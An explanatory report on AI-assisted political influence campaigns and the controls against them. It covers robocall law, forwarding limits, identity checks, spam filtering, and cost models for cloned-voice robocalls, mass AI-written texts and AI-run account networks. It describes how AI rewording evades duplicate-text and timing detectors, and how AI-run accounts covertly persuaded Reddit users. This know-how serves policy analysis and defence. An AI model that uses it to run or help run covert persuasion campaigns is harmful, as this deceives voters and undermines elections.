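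A campaign can also pay the platform to distribute its message. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought accounts ready to run adverts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and set one up themselves on X. Their adverts received 206,234 views for €130, or about 0.06 cents a view. A limit on posts per account does not prevent this, because the platform will show a single advert to as many people as the buyer can afford. The researchers left VKontakte out of this test because its advertisers must pass a complicated identity check that involves the government.

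### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp offers the clearest test of a sending cap. It encrypts messages end to end, so it can't judge their content, but it can limit forwarding. An early version let users forward a message to 256 chats at once. In 2018 the company tried a limit of 20 chats, or five in India. In January 2019 it extended the five-chat limit worldwide, as Owen (2019) reported for Nieman Lab.

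In April 2020, WhatsApp announced in *Keeping WhatsApp Personal and Private* (2020) that once a message had been forwarded many times, users could forward it to only one chat at a time. The company said its earlier limits had reduced total forwarding by 25%. Two weeks later, it reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

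WhatsApp produced both figures itself, and it had no comparison group without the limit. Forwarding had also surged at the start of the pandemic and might have fallen anyway. Users can also get around the limit by copying the text into a new message, which doesn't count as a forward. But a 70% fall in two weeks is hard to explain without the limit.

*Humor in Times of COVID-19 in Spain*, a study of jokes shared during lockdown, provides some independent evidence. It describes a drastic drop in the memes people received after the April change. Users had to send each meme to one group at a time, so they sent fewer and chose them more carefully. Some people proposed moving to Telegram, but the idea didn't catch on. A messaging app is useful only if a person's friends are on it, so users are less likely to switch apps to avoid a limit than scammers are to switch phone carriers. The study also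 found a downside to the limit, which was that people seemed sadder and talked less in their groups.

Even if forwarding falls, false stories may still reach most people in the end. Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, using a model of how diseases spread. They collected data from 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and treated groups as connected if they shared a member. In the simulation, one user sends a message to a few groups. Everyone in those groups sees it, and each has some chance of forwarding it to more groups, up to the forwarding limit.

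Compared with the original limit of 256, a limit of five made messages take up to about 100 times as long to spread, so one that would have crossed the network in an hour could take about four days. A sufficiently viral message still reached everyone.

Whether a delay is enough depends on how long people stay interested. About 80% of the images in the data circulated for no more than two days, so many would stop circulating before a slower spread took them far. But in simulations with the five-chat limit, a message that stayed active for 100 rounds before expiring still reached more than half of the users. In one version of the model, based on how quickly people in India reposted images, a message reached 60% of users there within 200 minutes.

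The data covers only public groups, and the study came before the stricter one-chat limit. Even under that limit, one chat could be a group of 256 people, and a user could forward the message again to another group. The limit slows people who share on impulse more than people determined to spread a message.

A later simulation produced better results for limits on reposting. *Managing disinformation on social media platforms* (Clemons, Schreieck and Waran, 2025) modelled a campaign that tries to change an election result by having influential users pass on false stories. If each person forwards a story ten times, the third wave contains 1,000 forwards, but if a limit reduces ten to six, it contains 216. With a limit of this kind on the most suspect stories, the simulated campaign failed even when it had twice as many influential users and ran more than four times as long.

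The researchers chose the model's values and did not fit them to a real campaign, so the result shows only how such a limit could work. They also assumed that a platform could identify suspect stories objectively. WhatsApp avoids that problem by counting forwards, but its limit applies equally to true stories. When Clemons and colleagues restricted the campaign's original posts instead, they found that the campaign might overcome the restriction by posting enough more, which a state with thousands of cheap accounts could do.

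### A few AI accounts on Reddit

Some campaigns stay well below sending limits. University of Zurich researchers used a small number of AI-run accounts to join debates on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. The accounts posted at low volume, and their arguments were reportedly several times as persuasive as those of human users.

Ten accounts at 10 cents each cost a dollar, so account prices are irrelevant to an operation of this size. If each account posted five comments a day, they would write 1,500 in a month. Any limit low enough to prevent this would also restrict Reddit's most active users. A search for coordinated accounts would also find little, since ten accounts in different discussions need never interact.

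Reddit's usual barrier for new accounts, a karma requirement, is also poorly suited to stopping AI-generated messages. Users earn karma by writing comments that other people like, and a persuasive AI model can do that as well as most people. Khachaturov and colleagues cite research suggesting that readers are unlikely to suspect that AI wrote such comments, so moderators receive few reports to act on.

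The low volume that protected the accounts also limited their audience. A campaign would need many more accounts to have the same conversations with millions of people, and the usual checks would then matter again. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that networks of fully autonomous AI accounts are running influence campaigns at scale. They expect campaigns that combine people and AI to come first.

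### Real people posting AI-written text

In one such combination, every account belongs to a real person. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call it "cyborg propaganda" and describe how it works:

1. An organiser uses an app to send supporters an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill.
2. An AI model writes a different post for each supporter, based on that person's background and earlier posts.
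3. The supporters publish the posts from their own accounts.
4. The app tracks the public's reaction, and the organiser adjusts the next instruction.

A campaign's real supporters correctly pass every account check, because they have their own phones, real friends and years of ordinary posts. Rate limits don't stop them either, since 5,000 supporters can produce 5,000 posts by posting only once each. The campaign also pays nothing for these accounts. Earlier campaigns of this kind often gave supporters a script, which platforms could detect by looking for identical posts, but AI can word each post differently.

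Parts of this system are already on sale. Kunst and colleagues cite an investigation into LogiVote, a platform that writes a unique comment for each user to post and has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Until 2022, an older app, Act.IL, organised supporters to spread political messages. Another company, Greenfly, advertises that its customers can "synchronize an army of advocates". The researchers treat such advertising as evidence of what companies say they can do, not of what customers have done. The examples don't show how common these campaigns are or how many people see them.

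It is also unclear whether platforms should stop them. Supporters have always repeated their party's arguments, and an app may help people with little influence be heard. But readers believe they are seeing thousands of independent opinions when one organiser has chosen the message. In 2018 Meta's rule against coordinated deception covered groups who misled others about who they were or what they were doing. According to research that Kunst and colleagues cite, the company later narrowed its focus to "adversarial threat actors", which leaves out most domestic supporters who post under their own names.

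Kunst and colleagues would regulate the companies behind these apps instead of the people posting. They propose treating the companies as political committees, which would have to disclose their role, and giving researchers access to platform data. An app is easier to regulate than the thousands of supporters who use it. But a small group could manage without an app by sharing instructions in a private chat and asking any AI model to reword them.

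### Stronger identity checks

If cheap accounts weaken rate limits, the obvious response is to allow each person only one account. Proof of personhood means showing that an account belongs to a distinct person, without necessarily revealing who. Maleki and colleagues mention "pseudonym parties", where people collect a credential in person. If every party takes place at the same time, nobody can attend two, so a campaign that wanted 10,000 accounts would need 10,000 people.

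This would be a much greater obstacle than a ten-cent phone check, but people could sell or lend their credentials. A fake account would then cost whatever a poor or indifferent person would accept for their credential, and cyborg propaganda suggests that committed supporters would charge nothing. The system would also exclude people who can't travel or don't trust the organisation that issues the credentials.

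Khachaturov and colleagues propose stricter checks only for accounts that reach many people. Governments would require platforms to sort users into three tiers:

| Tier | Typical account | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal accounts and hobby groups | None beyond the platform's ordinary rules |
| 2 | Local news pages and smaller influencers | Proof of identity, which the platform keeps private, and a short delay before posts appear |
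| 3 | Celebrities and national media | Independent fact-checking before the platform promotes a post |

They cite Reddit, where moderators already impose stricter rules as forums grow, as evidence that users will accept such a system. This example shows that the idea is practical, but not that it reduces manipulation.

The main objection concerns anonymity. Dissidents, abuse victims and people with unpopular opinions might speak only if nobody can identify them, and critics have long argued that real-name rules silence them. The proposal protects these users while their audience is small. But a single popular post would move an account into a higher tier, so a whistleblower would have to identify themselves just as their story began to spread. Promising to keep the name private wouldn't fully solve this, since a government could demand the platform's records or a hacker could steal them.

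The tiers would also miss some of the campaigns they are meant to stop. A network of 10,000 small accounts could stay in the first tier, which requires no proof. A new account with one viral post would face its identity check only after people had seen the post, as happened with the fake video about James Talarico. AI can also fake the documents. Ferrara describes a January 2024 demonstration on Reddit in which users generated an invented person and the images to prove that person's identity.

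Britain has made identity verification voluntary for users. The Online Safety Act requires the largest services to offer adults a way to verify their identity and to let them filter out accounts that haven't done so. Anonymous users can still post but may lose part of their audience. The effect on fake accounts will depend on how many readers turn the filter on. Those who do will still see posts that verified supporters copied from an app.

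## Political exemptions, free speech and wrongly blocked messages

Phone companies and platforms choose which messages to carry, but US law determines which automated messages need the recipient's permission. The law is less strict about political messages than about advertising, so a campaign can contact millions of people who never asked to hear from it without breaking a federal rule.

### Which political messages need consent

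The main law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). It forbids using an artificial or prerecorded voice to call a mobile phone without the recipient's prior consent, except in emergencies or for kinds of call that the FCC has exempted. The same rule applies to calls and texts from an autodialler, a term the courts now define narrowly.

Recipients can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. A campaign that played a recording to a million mobile phones without consent would risk at least $500 million in damages, far more than carriers charge in fees and fines.

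| Political message | Consent needed under the TCPA? |
|---|---|
| Call that a person dials and speaks | No |
| Recorded or AI voice to a home landline | No, up to three calls in 30 days |
| Recorded or AI voice to a mobile | Yes |
| Text to numbers from a voter list | Usually no |
| Text to randomly generated mobile numbers | Yes |

The landline exemption dates from a 1992 FCC order and covers noncommercial calls in general. Callers must let people opt out. Joining the national Do Not Call registry doesn't stop campaign calls, because the registry covers only sales calls.

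In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court made it easier to text people without their consent. It ruled that equipment counts as an autodialler only if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce phone numbers. Campaigns usually text voters from a list, so the consent rule for autodialled texts rarely applies to them.

Before that ruling, some courts had treated any system that dialled automatically from a list as an autodialler. Campaigns reduced this risk with "peer-to-peer" texting, in which a person presses a button to send each message. In May 2026 Joe Shields petitioned the FCC to rule that such a system is an autodialler if the person's only job is to click "send" on thousands of texts an hour. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) invited responses to his request. *Duguid* is a serious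 obstacle for Shields, because the Court's definition depends on how the equipment generates numbers, not on how much the person does.

The TCPA therefore does little to limit political texts. The carriers' own rules on registration and consent do most of that work.

### AI voices count as artificial

In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, the FCC ruled that the TCPA's limits on artificial voices apply to current AI tools that generate human voices. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) explains that AI had made the law's meaning less certain because an AI caller can sound human and respond to what the other person says.

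Under the ruling, a campaign can still use an AI voice to call landlines within the three-call limit, or to call mobiles whose owners have agreed. The same consent requirements apply whether a candidate clones their own voice or someone else impersonates them.

According to Cooley's *FCC* (2024), a law firm's note on the ruling, the faked number was enough to make the New Hampshire calls illegal, so the FCC did not have to decide whether a political exemption might cover the AI-generated voice. In Public Citizen's *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can’t Solve the Larger Problem*, the advocacy group's president, Robert Weissman, welcomed the ruling but said it was not enough to protect elections.

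The ruling also carries less weight in court than it did in 2024. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a TCPA case about faxes, the Supreme Court held that trial judges in private lawsuits must interpret the law themselves, giving the FCC's reading appropriate respect but not treating it as binding.

A judge could therefore decide that an AI voice is not "artificial", but few are likely to, because a voice made by a computer fits the ordinary meaning of the word. Some cases are harder, such as when AI software changes a live speaker's accent during a call. The decision also means that a campaign that relies on a lenient FCC interpretation can still lose in court if the judge reads the law more strictly.

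Later in 2024 the FCC proposed further rules that would require callers to tell people that agreeing to automated calls might also mean agreeing to AI-generated ones. The American Association of Political Consultants told the agency that the proposal was overly broad and expensive for campaigns (AAPC, 2024). The proposed definition of AI-generated calls covered texts as well as voices, and "predictive algorithms" as well as language models, so it could have included software much older and simpler than a voice-cloning tool.

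### The Club for Growth petition

On August 31, 2026, nine weeks before the midterm elections, the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to drop the consent requirement for noncommercial political calls to mobiles. The change would cover recordings and AI voices, and it would apply to all political callers, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). The group proposed conditions based on the landline rules:

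- A caller could make no more than three calls to a number in any 30 days.
- Each call would include an automated way to opt out.
- Each caller would keep its own do-not-call list.
- The recipient would not pay for the call.

Club for Growth called its request a waiver, but the FCC pointed out that the group was also seeking an exemption. The consent requirement appears in both the FCC's rules and the TCPA. The FCC can waive its own rule, but it can lift the TCPA's requirement only by using the exemption power Congress gave it.

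The group said it wanted to reach more voters before the midterms, including in more languages. It argued, "Current TCPA rules chill important political speech." It also said that more calls would make polls more accurate (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Its president, David McIntosh, compared campaign messages to the notices people get about deliveries, bank accounts and medical appointments, some of which the FCC already exempts.

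The landline comparison is reasonable. It is hard to explain why a recorded message about a tax bill should be lawful on a landline but not on a mobile when many households have only mobiles. The comparison with deliveries is weaker, because someone who gets a call about a parcel has usually ordered it.

Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warned that campaigns could imitate an opponent's voice. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice told Swenson that an AI system talking to a voter could make false promises about a candidate. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology said voters might not know how such a system recorded or reused what they said.

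The proposed cap would limit calls from each caller but not the total a voter receives. Rouzer (2026) made this objection for the National Consumer Law Center in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*. If 20 campaigns and committees each called the same voter three times in October, that voter would get 60 calls, all within the rules. A covert operator could do the same by setting up 20 front groups.

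Rouzer also objected that callers would have ten days to act on an opt-out. A voter who opted out of one caller's calls on October 24 could still get calls from them on election day, November 3. But the cap would limit that caller to two more calls, so the number of callers matters more than the delay.

The petition would not make it legal to lie to people about voting, since other state and federal laws would still apply. Harper was concerned that it could weaken a major deterrent. In 2020, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent robocalls to tens of thousands of people in mostly Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million under the TCPA. It had to show that they had played a recording to mobile phones without consent, but not that the message was false or had kept anyone from voting.

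The consent rule is useful against deceptive campaigns because the regulator can enforce it without considering a message's content. Prosecuting them under election law is harder, as the jury's acquittal of Steve Kramer over the New Hampshire calls shows.

The FCC accepted comments until October 5 and replies until October 19. An FCC spokesperson told Al Jazeera that the agency had no plans to move towards an order and that asking for comments was routine, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). The FCC appears not to have issued a ruling by early December. The midterms have passed, but the same argument will apply to the next election.

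### Free speech and the recipient's interest

Political consultants have already asked the Supreme Court for the freedom that Club for Growth wants. The TCPA originally treated political calls to mobiles like most other calls, but in 2015 Congress exempted calls to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the consultants argued that the law now favoured speech on one subject over another, which the First Amendment generally forbids, and asked the Court to strike down the whole ban on robocalls to mobiles.

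Six justices agreed that the debt exemption was unconstitutional, but seven decided that the remedy was to remove the exemption and keep the ban. Although the consultants won their main argument, they still could not make the calls.

Two appeals court decisions show how much a rule's wording matters. In *Cahaly v. LaRosa* (2015), a court struck down South Carolina's robocall restrictions because they singled out political and sales messages. In *Patriotic Veterans v. Indiana* (2017), another court upheld Indiana's broader restrictions because they did not discriminate by subject, even though they also prevented political calls.

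A rule about consent, volume or the right to use a phone number is therefore easier to defend than one about political content, but it must still serve an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary, and it must leave people other ways to communicate. TechFreedom (2024), a think tank that generally opposes regulation, argued that courts would examine a proposed rule on labelling AI content in television and radio adverts more strictly because the rule singled out political adverts.

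*Barr* could also work against Club for Growth. An exemption for political calls alone would favour one subject, as the debt exemption did, and a charity that still needed consent might challenge it. The landline exemption is safer because it covers many kinds of noncommercial calls. But the FCC's exemptions for delivery notices already favour some subjects, and it is hard to argue that delivery notices should be treated better than election messages.

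Rules that ignore content can still burden some speakers more than others. Suppose a school board candidate wants to phone 20,000 voters. With a recording, the campaign could do it in an afternoon, but ten volunteers each making 30 calls an hour would need about 67 hours apiece. A well-funded party can pay people to make those calls, so the consent rule reduces the small campaign's audience more.

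Recipients have interests too. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop unwanted mail from a particular sender, and said that nobody has a right to "press even 'good' ideas on an unwilling recipient". That law required people to object first, so it was closer to the opt-out Club for Growth proposed than to prior consent. But a phone call, unlike a letter, interrupts whatever the recipient is doing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the FCC that this interruption is at least as harmful when the call is political. Requiring prior consent also prevents unwanted first calls from each group, which may be most of the calls people get during an election.

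### Wrongly blocked messages

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A carrier or email service can refuse a lawful political message that the government could not ban, and the sender may be able to appeal only to the company.

In 2007 Verizon Wireless refused to let NARAL Pro-Choice America, an abortion-rights group, send texts to people who signed up for them. Verizon said it could block "controversial or unsavory" messages, but reversed its decision after the *New York Times* reported it. The refusal was a clear mistake because the recipients would have asked for the texts. A less prominent group might not have got the decision reversed so quickly.

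Today's registration system can exclude small groups even when no one objects to their views. A tenants' association with no tax number may have to register as a sole proprietor and accept the lowest sending limits. If the review takes weeks, the association can't text its members about a council vote two weeks away, while a professional campaign can prepare its registration months ahead.

It isn't clear how often carriers refuse legitimate groups. Neither the carriers nor The Campaign Registry appears to publish how many applicants are refused, why, or how many succeed on a second attempt. Without those figures, nobody can weigh any fall in spam against the number of lawful senders refused.

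There is better evidence on email. In a study of the 2020 US election, Hassan Iqbal and colleagues at North Carolina State University signed up for emails from presidential, Senate and House candidates and recorded which ones went to spam. They used accounts on three services:

| Service | Party whose emails went to spam more often | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Republicans | 59.3 |
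| Outlook | Democrats | 20.4 |
| Yahoo | Democrats | 14.2 |

These differences are large, but they don't show that any service intended to favour a party. Campaigns differ in how often they send emails, how they obtain addresses and how many recipients report them as spam. A filter that learns from these signals can treat the parties differently even if political affiliation isn't one of them. The gap in Gmail shrank when the researchers moved messages out of the spam folder, which suggests that the filter responded to users, though a voter who never checks that folder would not have had the same benefit.

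Republicans took the dispute to regulators and the courts. The Federal Election Commission dismissed a complaint that Google's filtering amounted to an illegal contribution to Democrats. The Republican National Committee also sued Google, alleging that Gmail sent its emails to spam at the end of the month, an important time for fundraising. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 and an amended version in 2024. In August 2025 Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson warned Google that partisan filtering might break consumer protection law. Google replied that its filters treat all senders the same.

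Apple faced a similar complaint in 2025 over an iPhone feature that sorts texts from unknown senders into a separate folder. The National Republican Senatorial Committee estimated that the feature could cost it $25 million and Republicans as a whole more than $500 million. The committee raises money by text, and it made these predictions before Apple released the feature.

They also don't show that Apple would be wrongly blocking messages. The texts still arrive, and people who want to hear from a campaign can save its number or look in the folder. Some of the lost donations would have come from people who never agreed to the texts and preferred not to see them. A fairer test would ask people which filtered messages they had wanted, then compare error rates by party and by sender size.

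### Privacy and political control

10DLC registration makes senders easier to trace, but the records also show who is organising and what they plan to say. A leak or court order could expose a group that neighbours, employers or the government dislike. The Supreme Court protected anonymous campaigning in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), after Ohio fined a woman for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Someone who wants to text the same argument to a whole town has to give their name to a gateway.

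Displaying the caller's name raises a smaller version of this problem. The FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking in CG Docket No. 17-59* (2025) would require carriers to show a verified name on calls with an A-level attestation. People could then choose which campaigns to answer without anyone judging the message for them. But a domestic violence refuge may not want its name to appear on a phone that a victim's partner can see.

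Checking what callers say would intrude on far more people. The FCC has asked about AI tools that listen to live calls and estimate the risk of a scam. EPIC (2024) joined the National Consumer Law Center and 24 other organisations in urging the agency to protect privacy, because a tool in the phone network could monitor every subscriber's conversations. In other comments, EPIC asked the FCC not to define the voices of disabled people's assistive devices as artificial. Otherwise, someone who uses one might need consent to make an ordinary call.

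Governments have used control over phone networks against their opponents. Before Uganda's 2011 election, the communications regulator told phone companies to block texts containing words such as "Egypt", "dictator" and "people power", Reuters reported. During Egypt's uprising that year, the authorities used emergency powers to make mobile networks send pro-government texts. Vodafone protested publicly after its customers had received the texts.

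The US has stronger courts and constitutional protections, but its regulator is still vulnerable to political pressure. Critics told Swenson that the FCC, which has become closely aligned with President Trump, has bypassed normal procedures for political ends. They cited an early review of several ABC stations' broadcast licences. Disney, ABC's parent company, is challenging it in court. No comparable case involving robocall enforcement is publicly known.

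A partisan FCC could still misuse its power to disconnect phone companies. Many companies have made mistakes in their database filings, so the FCC could punish those that carry its opponents' calls and overlook the rest. A provider might eventually win in court but still be disconnected on election day. Volume limits are harder to misuse this way, as long as they also apply to the government's supporters.

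## Choosing controls for three kinds of campaign

The right control depends on what the sender can't do without. Three hypothetical campaigns illustrate this: a cloned-voice robocall that reaches 20,000 voters in one evening, individually written texts to one million people, and 200 social media accounts that AI runs for 90 days. A volume limit that would delay the texts for months would have no effect on the robocall.

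The table fills in the formula for the cost per delivered message. It leaves out staff, software and lists of phone numbers.

| | Robocall | Texts | 200 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing or recording (*g*) | 0.75 cents, from $150 for one recording | 0.01 cents (assumed) | 0.06 cents, from 58 hours of computing at $4 an hour (price assumed) |
| Sending (*c*) | 5.2 cents, from $500 for 9,581 calls | 1.25 cents, from 0.45 in carrier charges and 0.8 for the gateway (gateway price assumed) | 0.17 cents, from $1 a month per account for internet connections (assumed) |
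| Identity (*p*) | Nothing, for a spoofed number | $91 for one registration | 10 cents per account |
| Messages per identity (*k*) | 20,000 | One million (assumed) | 1,800, at 20 a day (assumed) |
| Whole campaign | About $1,200 | About $12,700 | About $850 |

The robocall prices come from the fake Biden call. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) records the $150 payment and the number of calls, and Reuters reports that Steve Kramer said he paid $500 to have them sent. The computing time comes from Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026). *TeleTwin* simulated three months of activity on 100 Telegram channels in about 29 hours on one AI chip. The simulated channels posted and forwarded messages but didn't hold conversations, so 200 conversing accounts could need several times as much computing. Even ten times as much would add only about $2,100.

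Three situations give these costs per delivered message:

| Campaign | No control | Half of messages blocked | Identity lost early, no other blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robocall | 6.0 cents | 11.9 cents | 6.2 cents, if a $2 number (assumed) lasts 1,000 calls |
| Texts | 1.3 cents | 2.5 cents | 10.4 cents, if a registration lasts 1,000 texts |
| 200 accounts | 0.24 cents | 0.47 cents | 0.73 cents, if an account lasts one day |

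### A cloned-voice robocall to 20,000 voters

The sender needs a recording, a list of voters, a number to display and a company willing to place the calls. None of this takes long. Kramer emailed the script on a Saturday morning and had two versions of the recording about 75 minutes later. He asked for the calls to start at 6:15 the next evening, and the last one went out at 7:12. If they started on time, all 9,581 calls went out in less than an hour, too quickly for a traceback to stop them.

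Blocking half the calls would double the price of reaching each voter, but the whole campaign would still cost only $1,200. Checking the customer's identity before the calls begin could raise the cost much more, because it lets the authorities find the caller. Kramer's $6 million fine was about $626 per call. Even a 1% chance of paying such a fine would add $6.26 to the expected cost of each call, about 120 times the price of placing it. The threat of a fine would do little to deter a foreign government or someone using a false identity.

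The company that places the calls is in the best position to do the check. Kramer's request went to Voice Broadcasting, which used a related company, Life Corporation, to pass the calls to phone companies. Voice Broadcasting had the recording, the list of voters and the number to display. With Kramer's permission, it added a sentence telling people to ring that number to opt out. Phone companies further along the route couldn't hear the recording, but Voice Broadcasting could have rung the number and asked its owner about the message.

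If the voice-cloning service had refused, Kramer would have had to find another tool or an impressionist. Assuming an impressionist charged $1,000, the cost per call would have risen from 6.0 to 10.2 cents. The delay might have mattered more than the added cost, since he had only a day and a half. In *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (2024), the FCC commissioner blamed the harm on easy voice cloning combined with Lingo's false A-level attestation.

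Even with both controls, a caller could still rent a genuine number, use an ordinary-sounding AI voice and pass the customer check under a front group's name.

### Individually written texts to one million people

This sender needs a way to send in bulk and a cheap way to write. Before AI, writing would have been the main expense. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid people at least £12 an hour to persuade others in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. At £12 an hour, and assuming a person writes 60 texts an hour, a million texts would cost £200,000 to write. At the price assumed in the table, AI writes them for $100.

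Closing registrations early raises the sender's costs most. If each registration lasted for 1,000 texts, the price per text would be about eight times as high, and the sender would have to register 1,000 organisations. If each lasted for 10,000 texts, the price would rise only to 2.2 cents. If one recipient in 1,000 reports the text, a carrier that acts on the first report would stop the sender after about 1,000 texts, while one that waits for ten reports would allow about 10,000. But acting on a single report would let any annoyed voter shut down a lawful campaign, so a quick human review after the first few reports would be safer.

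A refusal by every capable model would matter a great deal, but the sender can run an open-weight model. Without any model, the sender could still send everyone the same text, which carriers would recognise more easily.

Senders can still switch to SIM farms, which also cost little per text, so carriers need to deactivate suspicious SIM cards as quickly as they close registrations. A genuine political committee can also still send a million misleading texts within the rules.

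### 200 accounts that converse for months

A campaign of this kind needs accounts that last long enough for people to recognise and trust them. Labour costs used to make such a campaign expensive. The expert debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study took about 95 seconds over each reply. At that speed, 4,000 messages would take 106 hours of work each day, which would cost about £114,000 over 90 days at £12 an hour.

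A limit on daily posts would hardly affect accounts that send 20 messages a day. Removing linked accounts together would disrupt the campaign much more. The formula understates this effect because it includes only the ten cents for a new account, not the relationships lost with the old one. If the platform also gave new accounts little reach, the operator might buy established ones. Published sales on one marketplace averaged about $730 per account, so 200 accounts would cost $146,000. Replacing them all every month would bring the campaign's total to $438,000. A patient operator could avoid most of this cost by opening cheap accounts a year in advance.

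Model refusals add little here because an operator can run an open-weight model on their own equipment, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did to run their simulated channels and write their test campaigns. If the operator uses a hosted model, an account ban by the AI company could still help, because the investigation might reveal all 200 accounts at once.

That leaves a small network that makes no obvious mistakes. It reaches few people unless its members join conversations that many people read.

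### What the persuasion studies mean for rate limits

How useful a volume limit is depends partly on whether many brief messages or one long conversation is more likely to change people's minds. Two studies from 2026 suggest that conversation is.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI moved people's agreement with a policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, while the debaters moved it by about 8. AI was also more than three times as effective as the fundraisers at raising real donations.

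The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote almost 300 words per reply, while the debaters wrote about 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its effect fell by about four points, and it tied with debaters who had practised against it. A platform could impose a similar limit on message length and reply speed. But fake accounts that pose as people already have to write at a believable speed, so the limit would barely affect them. They could still be about as persuasive as a well-coached debater.

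In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested brief, repeated persuasion by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever a related subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved support by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a broader three-question measure showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

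One reason for the gap is that the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw an argument. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise it saw more than twice as many arguments and were no more persuaded, so brief remarks seem to have little effect even when people see several.

Neither experiment involved fake accounts. A thousand apparent strangers who agree with one another might persuade people in a way that one chatbot can't, which would make volume more important. The participants were also paid to take part, while most people can ignore a stranger's messages about tax policy.

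With those reservations, the results suggest limiting how many strangers an account can contact each day, as well as how often it posts. Suppose one in 50 people approached stays for a full conversation. If 200 accounts could each contact five new people a day, they could hold 1,800 full conversations in 90 days, compared with 360 if each could contact only one. The limit wouldn't affect people talking to their friends, but it would burden organisers and journalists, and it wouldn't cover replies in public discussions.

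A volume limit on the million texts still reduces how many people see the message, but each text probably has little effect unless it starts a conversation, so carriers should also watch for senders that hold thousands of conversations at once. A daily limit low enough to make much difference to the robocall would also disrupt calls from schools and pharmacies.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign must therefore reach people shortly before they vote or keep talking to them, and it can't keep talking to them if the platform keeps removing its accounts.

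### How AI changes filtering and detection

Simple filters can miss campaigns that vary the wording or timing of their posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis added simulated campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to real data from up to 195 Telegram channels, then tested whether common detection methods could find them. A search for identical posts found every copy-and-paste campaign but did no better than chance once AI had reworded each post. A search for channels that posted at the same moment failed when the posts were spread over six hours.

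A method that compares meaning did much better. It found every campaign in which each channel pushed its message four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But when each channel did so only once a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign.

A strict rate limit reduces how many messages each account can send, but it may also slow a campaign enough to hide it. Platforms that lower their limits should compare accounts over longer periods so they have enough messages from each one.

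Lowering the threshold to catch quiet campaigns also flags genuine channels, and it affects some political groups more than others. In the hardest test, a setting that caught 80% of the campaign's channels also flagged about 17% of the genuine ones. It flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, but a platform that acted on such results without human review could silence one side of a conflict more than another.

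Filters for repeated text still have some use because many senders don't vary their messages. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of messaging scams described on Reddit, found that some types of scam rely on reused scripts.

AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own, can also run the accounts. *IO Factory* describes how an agent with a memory and access to a platform can keep up one identity for a long time while sharing a goal with the rest of its network. There is still more evidence of AI helping people run campaigns than of AI running them alone. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no measurable loss of credibility.

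Defenders can use AI on the same accounts. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on AI-written imitations of real users. Given one post by an AI-run account and one by a person, the detector rated the AI's post as more suspicious about 72% of the time. With 20 messages from each account, the figure rose to 97%. An account that sends 20 messages a day would provide that much text on its first day.

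Those test accounts dated from 2023 and had given themselves away. The researchers also found larger models harder to detect. Many honest people use AI to polish their posts, so AI writing alone is not evidence of deception. Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against using their detector to ban accounts automatically. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* suggests that an invented character may also be detectable because it is too consistent from one discussion to the next.

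Salman and colleagues found that several AI filters together caught more disguised spam texts than one did. Flagging a text if any filter classified it as spam gave the best results, but also flagged more harmless texts.

Phones can screen unknown callers before ringing. In September 2025, Apple added an iPhone feature that prompts these callers to give their name and reason for calling. A conversational AI voice can respond properly, though a simple recording can't. Apple doesn't appear to have published figures on how many unwanted calls the feature stops.

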